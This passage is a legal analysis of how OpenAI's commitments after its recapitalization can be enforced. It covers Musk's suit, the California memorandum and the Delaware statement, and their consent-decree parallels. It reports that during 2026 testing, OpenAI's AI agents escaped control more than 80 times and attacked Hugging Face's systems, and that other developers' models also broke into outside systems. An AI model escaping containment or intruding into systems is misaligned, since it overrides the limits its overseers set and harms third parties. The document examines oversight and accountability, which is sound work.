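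Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the state's attorney general much longer, ten years from when the claim arises. OpenAI became a commercial business in stages, and the table shows how the deadline changes depending on which stage gave rise to the claim. It assumes that each event, if it was a breach, started its own limitation period that day.

| Event | Date | Could Musk sue over it in August 2024? | Attorney general's deadline |
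|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces its for-profit subsidiary | March 2019 | No | March 2029 |
| Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion | July 2019 | No | July 2029 |
| Microsoft invests a further $2 billion | March 2021 | No, about five months too late | March 2031 |
| Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | January 2023 | Yes | January 2033 |
| OpenAI completes its recapitalization | October 2025 | It had not happened yet | October 2035 |

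Musk argued that the breach was not complete until 2023, when Microsoft's investment removed the caps on profits, or at least that he had not known about it before then. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019.

The evidence on what Musk knew was mixed, but much of it weakened his case. Altman sent him a draft of the subsidiary's terms in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and he replied to neither. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", almost a year before the cut-off. But Gonzalez Rogers saw no evidence that Altman had told him the details of the profit cap or about the nonprofit's transfer of "substantially all" of its assets to the new business.

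A donor who challenges a nonprofit's gradual conversion to a for-profit can easily sue too early or too late. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit still controlled everything and that investors' profits were capped. When he sued in 2024, OpenAI replied that he should have sued years earlier. A plaintiff can argue that each new step is a new breach with its own three-year deadline for suing. The defendant will answer that the later steps only carried out a change the plaintiff already knew about.

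An attorney general who has ten years to sue can wait to see the combined effect of the steps. California's attorney general could in principle still sue over the creation of the subsidiary in 2019, although the agreement not to object to the recapitalization would make that awkward. Waiting is risky even for an attorney general, because a court will hesitate to undo a structure after investors have put more than $100 billion into it.

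A donor can avoid much of this trouble with a written gift agreement that states the purpose, reserves the donor's right to sue, and lists the events that count as a breach, such as moving more than a tenth of the charity's assets into a company with outside investors. The agreement should require the charity to report any such event in writing, so that nobody can later dispute when the donor found out. If the two sides then want to negotiate, they can sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline for suing. Musk could have asked for all of this in 2016, when OpenAI badly needed his money.

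### One public enforcer or several

The strongest reason for leaving enforcement to an attorney general is that private plaintiffs have their own interests. Musk's company, xAI, competes with OpenAI, and he had tried to buy the assets he said he was protecting. Although he asked for the money to go to the charity rather than himself, removing OpenAI's leaders and undoing its recapitalization would have helped xAI a great deal, whether or not it helped the public. Defending such cases also takes up a charity's money and its directors' time.

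The worry about a flood of lawsuits is less convincing for directors and large donors, because there are few of them and most can't afford to fight a company like OpenAI for two years. It is a stronger argument against a rule that lets anyone sue, which California doesn't have.

A self-interested plaintiff can also bring evidence to the public. Brockman's notes became public because Musk sued and his lawyers obtained them. An attorney general can demand the same documents but may settle without publishing any of them, and the public would then never learn how strong the case was.

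The main risk with a single enforcer is that the attorney general does nothing. Attorneys general have many other duties, and their charity offices are small. Lott and colleagues surveyed the offices for the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School in 2016 and counted about 355 full-time-equivalent staff nationwide. Nearly a third of the offices had less than one full-time person. The United States has well over a million charities, or at least about 3,000 for each employee. The survey is ten years old, and California's office is among the larger ones, but even a large office would find it hard to spare several lawyers for a case against OpenAI.

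Attorneys general in California and Delaware are elected, so they may also be reluctant for political reasons to sue a popular company that employs many people in the state. Or they may have good reasons not to sue, such as weak evidence or the chance of a better result through negotiation. Outsiders usually can't tell which explanation is right, because the office doesn't have to give its reasons.

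The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* treats the verdict as a sign that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. That is fair, but Musk was an unusual plaintiff who had known about the changes for years. A donor with a written agreement who sued within months would have had a much better chance. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* notes that the case did not resolve the question of donor intent, so other donors still don't know how much legal weight an informal understanding with a charity's founders carries.

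Relator status is a sensible compromise in principle, because a private party pays for the case and the attorney general can turn away a competitor or take over if the relator starts to pursue its own interests. But an applicant can't become a relator until the attorney general answers, and Musk and Zilis were still waiting for an answer when the judge dismissed their self-dealing claim. The legislature could require a written decision within, say, 90 days. The attorney general could still refuse, but would have to do so openly and while other people had time to sue.

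## Attaching conditions to an attorney general's non-objection

An attorney general who can sue over a charity's assets can also use that power to bargain. Under OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, a public benefit corporation would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have had no control over it but would have given money to health care, education and science. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI dropped that plan after "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta.

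In May 2025, OpenAI answered a petition against the restructuring by telling Bonta that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" (OpenAI, 2025). It later accepted about twenty conditions without ever conceding that the law required it to change course.

Not For Private Gain compared the first proposal with the outcome. The nonprofit was originally going to receive a stake reportedly worth about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company. It ended up with 26%, worth about $130 billion, and the power to choose the board. The officials may not deserve all the credit, because Musk's lawsuit and public criticism were pushing OpenAI in the same direction. But Jennings had hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser, so she didn't have to rely on OpenAI to determine what the nonprofit was owed.

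### The memorandum as a contract

In paragraph 22 of the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Attorney General Bonta agrees not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization, provided that OpenAI gave his office accurate information and left out nothing material. If OpenAI had hidden a side deal that let an investor pick directors, Bonta could have argued that he was free to object. Paragraph 22 is less useful against a promise that OpenAI broke later, because it mostly concerns what OpenAI told him before the deal.

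Only the attorney general and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation are parties to the agreement. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed for the Foundation, even though the agreement is about controlling that company. Many of the promises describe what OpenAI Group will do. If OpenAI Group broke one, Bonta would probably have to sue the Foundation for failing to make its subsidiary comply.

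Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, so the parties wouldn't have to argue about where to sue. But the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, and damages would be hard to prove, since California loses no money when OpenAI publishes a report late. Bonta could instead ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. A judge could easily order OpenAI to publish the report, but could not order a safety committee to use good judgment.

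Bonta also has powers that don't come from the memorandum, and paragraph 23 preserves both sides' rights in other litigation. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that the attorneys general could act under charity law if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons.

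The memorandum gives nobody else an express right to sue. Californians could argue that it was meant to benefit them, because Bonta signed on behalf of the state's people, but they would probably lose. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), several companies had taken federal money in return for promising jobs to poor residents of East Los Angeles. When the jobs didn't appear, some residents sued. The California Supreme Court held that they had no claim, because the government had bargained for a public program, not a right that each resident could enforce.

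The memorandum has no expiry date and, under paragraph 27, ends only if both parties agree in writing, so OpenAI can't wait it out. But an attorney general can release OpenAI without asking a court or telling the public, much as an investor can waive a covenant. California elects its attorney general, so OpenAI may one day negotiate with someone more sympathetic.

Some of the promises are also narrower than they appear. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". But paragraph 4 only requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles" the company will use. OpenAI can arguably comply by leaving it on its website. Not For Private Gain points out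 that the commitment isn't in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

### The power to halt a release

The most important safety condition, in paragraph 11, lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee require OpenAI to reduce a risk. It also lets the committee halt the release of a model even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. If the committee could halt only models that failed those thresholds, OpenAI's staff could overrule it by pointing to a passing test result.

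The committee's authority comes from two documents that OpenAI has not published. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers in a written consent dated 15 September 2024. Paragraph 9 also requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The right must be consistent with OpenAI's practice before the recapitalization, but few outsiders know what that practice was.

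The memorandum protects these powers unevenly. The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period, so a day might be enough. For a material amendment to the contract with OpenAI Group, the attorney general only has to receive a copy "promptly", which could mean after the amendment takes effect.

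The power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models. But the committee's authority seems to be wider than that. Paragraph 9 has it oversee model development as well as deployment, so it could probably have stopped the test if somebody had told it what was happening. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. If employees don't report a problem to the company's board, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not hear about it.

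The memorandum requires only the chair to stay off OpenAI Group's board. It doesn't set the committee's size or voting rules, so members who sit on both boards could outvote him. Until September 2026, all the other Foundation directors sat on both. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the Foundation's warrant rewards it for a rapid rise in the share price. A committee of the Foundation's directors might be a little less willing to delay a profitable model.

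Some evidence suggests that the committee does its job. Kolter testified at Musk's trial that, besides its two formal requests for a delay, the committee had held up other models by asking for more information before its final review. He said he had met no resistance, but he gave few details. If management has always accepted the committee's requests, the committee has not yet had to use its power against management's wishes.

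OpenAI also had not updated its written procedures to reflect the agreement. As of early September, it had last revised its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, in April 2025, so the framework didn't mention the committee's power to stop a release.

### Would giving up the Class N stock trigger notice?

Paragraph 2 allows the Foundation to return its Class N stock to OpenAI Group, and its board could decide to do so shortly before a stock market listing. Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the Foundation *consents to* any of four things: a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to its mission, a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

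Surrendering the stock isn't on the list. It might not need a charter amendment either, because the charter could still describe rights that nobody held. Bonta would have to argue that the surrender was a change of control, a term the memorandum doesn't define. He would have a good case, because the Foundation would lose the power to choose the whole board.

OpenAI could reply that commercial contracts usually define a change of control as somebody *acquiring* control, and that no single shareholder would have a majority afterward. It could also argue that the Foundation would be acting on its own, not consenting to something the company did. A court would probably side with Bonta, because it would make little sense to require notice before the Foundation reduces its rights but not before it gives them all up. The drafters could have settled the question by adding "or surrendering, transferring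 or converting any of its Class N stock".

| Event | What the memorandum gives the attorney general |
|---|---|
| The Foundation agrees to a takeover of OpenAI Group | 21 days' notice |
| The Foundation agrees to let ordinary shareholders elect some directors | 21 days' notice |
| The Foundation surrenders its Class N stock | Probably 21 days' notice |
| The Foundation sells its ordinary shares but keeps the Class N stock | No notice |
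| The Foundation's board cuts the safety committee's authority | Advance notice, with no minimum period |
| The Foundation and OpenAI Group rewrite the contract behind the committee's approval right | A copy, promptly |
| OpenAI Group lists its shares | No notice, unless the listing involves one of the changes above |

Three weeks is a short time to study a complicated transaction, but under paragraph 20 the 21 days don't start until the Foundation has supplied all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. If Bonta then disliked the plan, he would have to persuade OpenAI to change it or ask a court to stop it.

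### Delaware's version

Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on 28 October 2025, a day after the date on California's memorandum. Most of its commitments match California's, including the safety committee's power to halt releases and the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions. Only California obtained promises about keeping the headquarters in the state.

Having two attorneys general involved makes the conditions harder to loosen. If a future California attorney general released OpenAI from the memorandum, the company's commitments to Delaware would remain. Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, may also be better placed to challenge the directors, because Delaware law defines their duties. Her office describes her as representing the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

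The duplication may lead each official to assume that the other is monitoring OpenAI. Small differences in wording can also make OpenAI's promises unclear, as happened with the second independent director.

### The first year

Under paragraph 14, OpenAI had a year to make the two boards slightly more separate. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow their developers' intentions. He does not sit on OpenAI Group's board.

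Under California's text, "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In October 2025 this most naturally meant that one of the seven directors on both boards would leave the company's board. Christiano was a new director, so none of the seven had to leave it. Delaware asked only for two directors who don't sit on the company's board, and the Foundation has two now that Christiano has joined. Bonta could complain about the difference but would gain little, because OpenAI did add somebody independent and well qualified.

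The overlap between the boards hardly changed. In July OpenAI had added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both. At the recapitalization, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also served on the company's board, and now nine of eleven do. If those nine disagreed with Kolter and Christiano about what the mission required, they would outvote them.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California groups, thinks this falls well short of what the attorneys general should have accepted. In May 2026 it asked Bonta to have the nonprofit's assets independently valued before any listing, and to review whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments. Teri Olle, who directs one of the member groups, said Bonta needed to "step in and revisit his agreement with OpenAI", according to the Economic Security Project. The coalition's *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the deal, concluded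 that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

The report card also criticizes directors' outside interests. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all hold shares. Paragraph 15 requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, meaning they don't work for the company and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. But it lets the board decide which interests are serious enough to count. An attorney general could have made the condition firmer by setting a limit, such as $1 million of shares in any company that does business with OpenAI.

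The coalition's complaint that OpenAI removed safety from its mission as part of the restructuring is less convincing. The word "safely" did disappear from the mission statement on OpenAI's tax return, but The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* reports that the return covered 2024, the year before the deal. Paragraph 3 of the memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no announced change to it.

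The safety committee's resources are a more serious problem. Its members are part-time, and as of September Not For Private Gain could find no evidence that they had their own staff for overseeing the company. Paragraph 13 entitles the Foundation to people and services from OpenAI Group free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. So the Foundation could insist on a team of safety engineers for the committee. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said at Musk's trial that the PBC does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". If the directors see the Foundation that way, they are unlikely to ask for engineers.

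Other promises are hard for outsiders to check. Under paragraph 18, senior company executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations. The meetings are private, and nothing public shows how often they happen or what they cover. The paragraph doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee, although its members would be the obvious people to ask about a dangerous model.

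Paragraph 17 requires a public report on the company's progress toward its mission at least once a year. OpenAI had not published one by early September, and the first was due by late October if the year ran from the recapitalization. The memorandum barely specifies what the report must contain. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to explain how OpenAI defines a safety decision and when the committee has used its powers.

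The group reviewed twenty commitments and rated OpenAI "compliant" on five. It rated another eight "presumed compliant", often because it had seen no sign of a breach. Three were "potentially noncompliant", and the rest were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The group is a critic of OpenAI, but its ratings don't show the company ignoring the deal. Even specialist lawyers following the company closely could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments.

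### The investigations after the Hugging Face attack

In September 2026 Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack. He was also checking whether AI companies complied with state laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Charity law was not on that list. Around 1 October he served an investigative subpoena, which the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

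Delaware followed a month later. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Jennings's office had also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena.

Neither official needed the 2025 agreements to ask these questions. Iowa's attorney general was leading a coalition of 15 states that had asked OpenAI for information about the same attack, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. California and Delaware also had a promise of regular meetings and advance notice of certain changes.

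Bonta was not satisfied with the answers he got, and on 16 November he sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

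The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, OpenAI may have broken its promise in paragraph 18 to give the attorney general timely information, depending on what it told him in their meetings.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that the state was targeting only OpenAI for a problem that all the leading AI developers had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic's and Meta's models have indeed broken into other organizations' systems too. Those incidents may be a good reason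 to sue the other developers or pass a law, but they don't refute the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own testing.

#### Why the choice of claims matters

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. IBTimes UK describes one claim under each, so the suit appears to include no separate claim for breach of the memorandum or of a charitable trust. The complaint's first nine paragraphs mention neither the memorandum nor the Safety and Security Committee.

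The memorandum could still be evidence in the case. A business that breaks almost any other law also violates the Unfair Competition Law, so the state could in principle use a breach of charity law to prove an unfair competition claim. The state could also cite OpenAI's promises in the memorandum to argue that the company misled the public.

Bonta had good reasons to prefer the claims he chose. Under the memorandum's mission-only rule, he would have to show what OpenAI Group's directors considered, but employees seem to have made most of the decisions about the tests. His public nuisance claim requires him to show that OpenAI's testing created a serious and unreasonable danger to the public, regardless of what the directors were thinking. His Unfair Competition Law claim requires him to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading, but not that it meant to deceive anyone.

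Unlike the memorandum, that law also provides a penalty. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If each of the roughly 17,000 actions the agents took against Hugging Face were a violation, they would owe $85 million. Counting misleading statements could produce a far larger total. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh. The penalties were that large because the company had circulated so many brochures and other messages.

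Any penalty against the Foundation would come out of charitable assets, which is awkward because the attorney general is supposed to protect them. An injunction would probably do more to change OpenAI's behavior. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to install monitoring systems or secure its testing environments, but the suit would force it to do both, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

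The choice of claims does not mean that OpenAI kept its promises or that Bonta thinks the memorandum is unenforceable. He can still bring a charity claim later, and the memorandum says he "expressly reserves all rights". Different lawyers in his office signed the memorandum and the complaint, so the choice may partly reflect which team investigated the attack. Suing over the memorandum might also have raised questions about how closely his office had supervised OpenAI during the first nine months.

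But Bonta could have brought the same two claims against a developer that had never signed an agreement with him. In the first serious test of OpenAI's safety since the recapitalization, he appears to have relied on ordinary state law rather than the conditions he had negotiated.

### Lessons from hospital sales

Attorneys general were attaching conditions to charities' transactions long before OpenAI. The California Wellness Foundation received its money from the charitable assets of Health Net, a health insurer, when nonprofit health companies became for-profit in the 1990s. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the Wellness Foundation's chief executive cited that history when he urged Attorney General Bonta to intervene.

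A single payment like that is easy to check. Hospital sales are closer to OpenAI's case, because the buyer makes promises about its conduct for years to come. Since the late 1990s, a nonprofit hospital in California has generally needed the attorney general's written consent before selling to a for-profit buyer. The attorney general often requires the buyer to keep the emergency room open and spend a minimum amount on care for the poor. The power to refuse consent gives the attorney general more leverage than Bonta had with OpenAI, where he could only threaten to sue. There seems to be little systematic evidence on how often hospital buyers comply, but a few disputes are instructive.

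The closest parallel is in North Carolina, where Attorney General Josh Stein agreed in 2019 not to object when the hospital company HCA bought Mission Health for about $1.5 billion. HCA promised to keep certain services for ten years, and Stein obtained an independent monitor and the right to enforce the promise. He sued in December 2023, alleging that HCA had let emergency and cancer care deteriorate so badly that it was no longer really providing them. HCA replied that it still offered the services and had not promised any particular quality. OpenAI could make much the same argument about its safety committee, since the memorandum sets out what the committee may do but not how thoroughly it must review a model.

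Bankruptcy is a more drastic way to escape conditions. In 2015 Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, approved new management for a struggling chain of six Catholic hospitals on condition that they preserve services for years. An earlier bidder, Prime Healthcare, had withdrawn because of similar conditions. The chain, renamed Verity, filed for bankruptcy in August 2018. Santa Clara County then offered $235 million for two of the hospitals, provided it could buy them free of Harris's conditions. Her successor, Xavier Becerra, objected, but in *In re Verity Health System of California* (2018) the bankruptcy court approved the sale. The court treated the conditions as an interest in the hospitals' property, which a bankruptcy sale can remove.

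The following year another company, Strategic Global Management, agreed to pay $610 million for the remaining four. It refused conditions that Becerra had added, and the court again ruled that the sale could go ahead without them. The buyer still failed to complete the purchase, and one of the four, St. Vincent in Los Angeles, closed in January 2020. Supporters of the buyers could fairly say that the conditions had made the hospitals harder to rescue, and conditions cannot keep a hospital open if nobody will pay for it.

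An AI developer's bankruptcy would create a different danger because its models would still work. A buyer might want OpenAI's models without the committee that can halt their release, and the *Verity* rulings would help it argue for that. Bankruptcy law requires nonprofits to follow state law when they transfer property, but that rule wouldn't apply to OpenAI Group, which is a for-profit company. OpenAI doesn't look close to insolvency, but it depends on raising enormous sums, and an attorney general negotiating for the long term should consider what happens if investors stop funding it.

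When Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha, approved a change of ownership at Prospect Medical Holdings in 2021, he required the company to set aside $80 million for its two hospitals in the state as a safeguard. He sued in 2023 over the hospitals' unpaid bills, and the next year a judge ordered Prospect to pay about $17 million of them.

Bonta could ask for something similar if OpenAI needs his cooperation before a listing. OpenAI Group might put $5 billion in escrow at a bank and get back $500 million each year that it publishes its report on time and an outside reviewer confirms that the safety committee received every incident report. If OpenAI failed to meet either condition, that year's money would go to an independent charity that tests AI models. As with an investor's put right, the lawyers would have to justify the amount as an estimate of the harm.

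## Binding a developer by consent decree

If OpenAI broke its memorandum with California, the attorney general would have to sue over a contract that sets no penalty. A consent decree would strengthen his position because he could ask a judge to punish the company for disobeying a court order. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can get much the same result from a consent order that it issues itself.

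Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Muse AI models, has been under an FTC privacy order since 2012. A later version also changed how Meta's board works. The FTC's attempts to enforce and tighten the order are probably the best guide to how a decree about AI safety would fare.

### How the FTC makes an order

Suppose a developer tells customers that its AI agents can't reach the internet during safety tests, but some of them get out and break into a hospital's computers. To act, the FTC has to show that the developer deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, not just that the tests were dangerous. Unfair treatment means causing consumers a substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits didn't outweigh. The false statement about the tests would probably be easier to prove than unfairness.

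The FTC's staff start by sending civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas for documents, written answers or testimony. If they conclude that the developer broke the law, they draft a complaint and a proposed order and negotiate the terms with its lawyers. A developer that settles usually doesn't admit the allegations, but it gives up its rights to have a hearing and to challenge the order in court. In return it avoids years of litigation and gets some say over the order's wording.

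A majority of the FTC's commissioners must accept the settlement, and they may issue a complaint only if they have "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law. The agency then publishes the complaint and the proposed order, normally takes public comments for 30 days, and votes again on whether to make the order final.

Public comments on a proposed consent order don't necessarily change the result. In May 2024 the FTC proposed an order to keep oil executive Scott Sheffield off Exxon's board. Sheffield disputed the case against him in a 23-page comment, but the commission approved the order in January 2025. Commissioner Holyoak, one of the two who dissented, complained that the majority had let six months pass after the comment period without correcting its mistakes (Holyoak 2025).

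Consumer-protection orders typically last 20 years. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, because Congress reserved penalties mostly for companies that break an existing order or a specific rule. A developer may therefore pay little under its first order but could face large penalties for breaking it.

### How a court enters a decree

To get a court-entered decree, the authority files a complaint, often on the same day as a signed settlement, and asks the judge to approve the terms. The Tunney Act requires 60 days of public comment when the Justice Department settles a civil antitrust case. No similar rule covers the FTC's consumer-protection settlements in court.

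Judges check that a settlement is fair and doesn't harm the public interest, but they can't rewrite it and rarely reject it. In 2011 Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve a $285 million settlement between Citigroup and the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because the bank hadn't admitted the facts. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that he had demanded too much.

A company can agree to more than a judge could have imposed after a trial, as the Supreme Court held in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986). For instance, a developer could accept a safety committee with power to stop releases, even if no judge would order one as the remedy for a misleading advertisement. But the terms must relate to the dispute and serve the purpose of the law the lawsuit is based on. A lawsuit about false safety claims could easily support a promise to test models, but it would be a weaker basis for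 changing how shareholders elect directors.

| | FTC consent order | Court-entered decree |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The commissioners, by majority vote | A judge |
| Who can enforce it | The FTC and the Justice Department | Usually only the parties |
| What a breach can lead to | Civil penalties and a court order to comply | Contempt, plus any penalties in the decree or a statute |
| Who can loosen it | The commissioners | The judge |

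### Why outsiders usually cannot enforce either one

The FTC usually refers a breach of its order to the Justice Department, which has 45 days to take the case before the FTC can sue for penalties itself. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act. In *Holloway v. Bristol-Myers* (1973), buyers of the painkiller Excedrin sued its maker under the act over the drug's advertising. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress had left enforcement to the FTC.

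Outsiders have little more power to enforce a court decree. *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975) grew out of an antitrust decree that required a trading-stamp company to offer cheap shares to shops that had used its stamps. The Supreme Court remarked that people who aren't parties to such a decree can't enforce it, even if the parties meant to benefit them. Federal procedure makes an exception when an order grants relief to someone who isn't a party, but judges are reluctant to find such relief in a government's decree unless the text is clear.

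To get the order enforced, the hospital in the example can therefore only complain to the FTC, which may not act. It could still sue the developer for its own losses, but that wouldn't make the developer obey the order.

### Contempt and civil penalties

A judge uses civil contempt to make a company comply or to compensate the people it has harmed. For example, a judge could give a developer a deadline to restore the monitoring it had promised and fine it $1 million for each day it is late, so a developer that met the deadline would pay nothing. The authority must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the company breached the decree, but it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to.

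Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. It requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and a jury if the fines are serious. In April 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who also presided over Musk's case, held Apple in civil contempt for defying her injunction on in-app payments and asked prosecutors to consider a criminal case. Her injunction followed a trial, but contempt works the same way when a settlement is entered as a consent decree.

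Neither kind of contempt is much use if the decree is vague. Under *United States v. Armour* (1971), judges interpret a decree by its text, not by what the authority hoped to achieve. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court added that a judge shouldn't impose civil contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order prohibited the conduct. A developer could nearly always find such a doubt if it had agreed to "appropriate" testing, but not if it had agreed to give an outside evaluator 30 days with each model.

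A company that violates an FTC order faces civil penalties, which in 2025 could reach $53,088 per violation. If the company fails to do something the order requires, each day counts as a separate violation, so a year without the required monitoring would cost at most about $19 million. But if the company deceived 100,000 customers and a court counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $5.3 billion. Judges set the amount within the maximum, taking into account the harm, the company's good faith and its ability to pay.

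### Meta's two orders

The FTC's 2012 order settled allegations that Facebook, as Meta was then called, told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. Facebook agreed not to mislead users about privacy, to run a comprehensive privacy program and to have outsiders assess it every two years.

The promises didn't prevent the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Seven years after the order, the Justice Department sued Facebook for violating it, according to the D.C. Circuit (2024). Facebook settled in July 2019 for $5 billion. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the FTC's chairman said this was 9% of the company's 2018 revenue and about 23% of its profit. At the maximum penalty per violation then in force, $5 billion would cover about 118,000 violations.

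The settlement also changed how Facebook governed itself. According to the FTC's fact sheet, the company had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, and only a supermajority could remove the committee's members. Facebook also had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product and let an independent assessor monitor its conduct, according to the Department of Justice. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify each year that the company was complying. Shareholders bear the cost of a corporate fine, but a false certification could bring Zuckerberg personal civil and criminal penalties, including prison.

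Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, said it imposed "no meaningful changes to the company's structure or financial incentives", according to the South China Morning Post. Facebook's lawyer, Colin Stretch, said it would require "a fundamental shift" in how the company worked. Chopra was right about the incentives, because Facebook kept the business model that rewarded it for collecting data. Zuckerberg also kept most of the shareholder votes. But the settlement went further than OpenAI's memorandum in one respect, by making a named executive personally answerable for what he told the government.

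Privacy groups asked the court to reject the deal. Judge Timothy Kelly called the alleged misconduct "stunning" but deferred to the government's judgment and approved the settlement in April 2020, nine months after the government filed it. The FTC then issued a new administrative order. A government brief, FTC (2023), treats the court's order and the agency's order as separate documents, a distinction that became important when the FTC sought further requirements.

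#### The attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to run an effective privacy program and told it to show cause why the agency shouldn't change the order. KSL's *Meta cannot delay FTC from reopening privacy probe, court says* reported that the FTC wanted to ban Meta from profiting from minors' data and to extend the limits on facial recognition. The FTC also proposed that Meta release no new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy program fully complied. This would have given the assessor a power close to that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, except that the assessor would have come from outside the company.

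Meta denied misleading parents about its protections for children and argued that it had already settled these matters and paid $5 billion. It asked Kelly to stop the FTC. He ruled in November 2023 that he had no authority over the change, because the FTC was modifying its own order, not his. Meta then sued on constitutional grounds, arguing that the FTC shouldn't be both investigator and judge and that Meta had a right to a jury.

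The courts sided with the FTC at first. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* notes that Meta had agreed to the earlier change and opposed only this one. In March 2024, Judge Randolph Moss declined to halt the proceedings, and two weeks later the D.C. Circuit did the same, finding that none of Meta's five constitutional arguments was likely to succeed, as Mehrotra (2024) reported.

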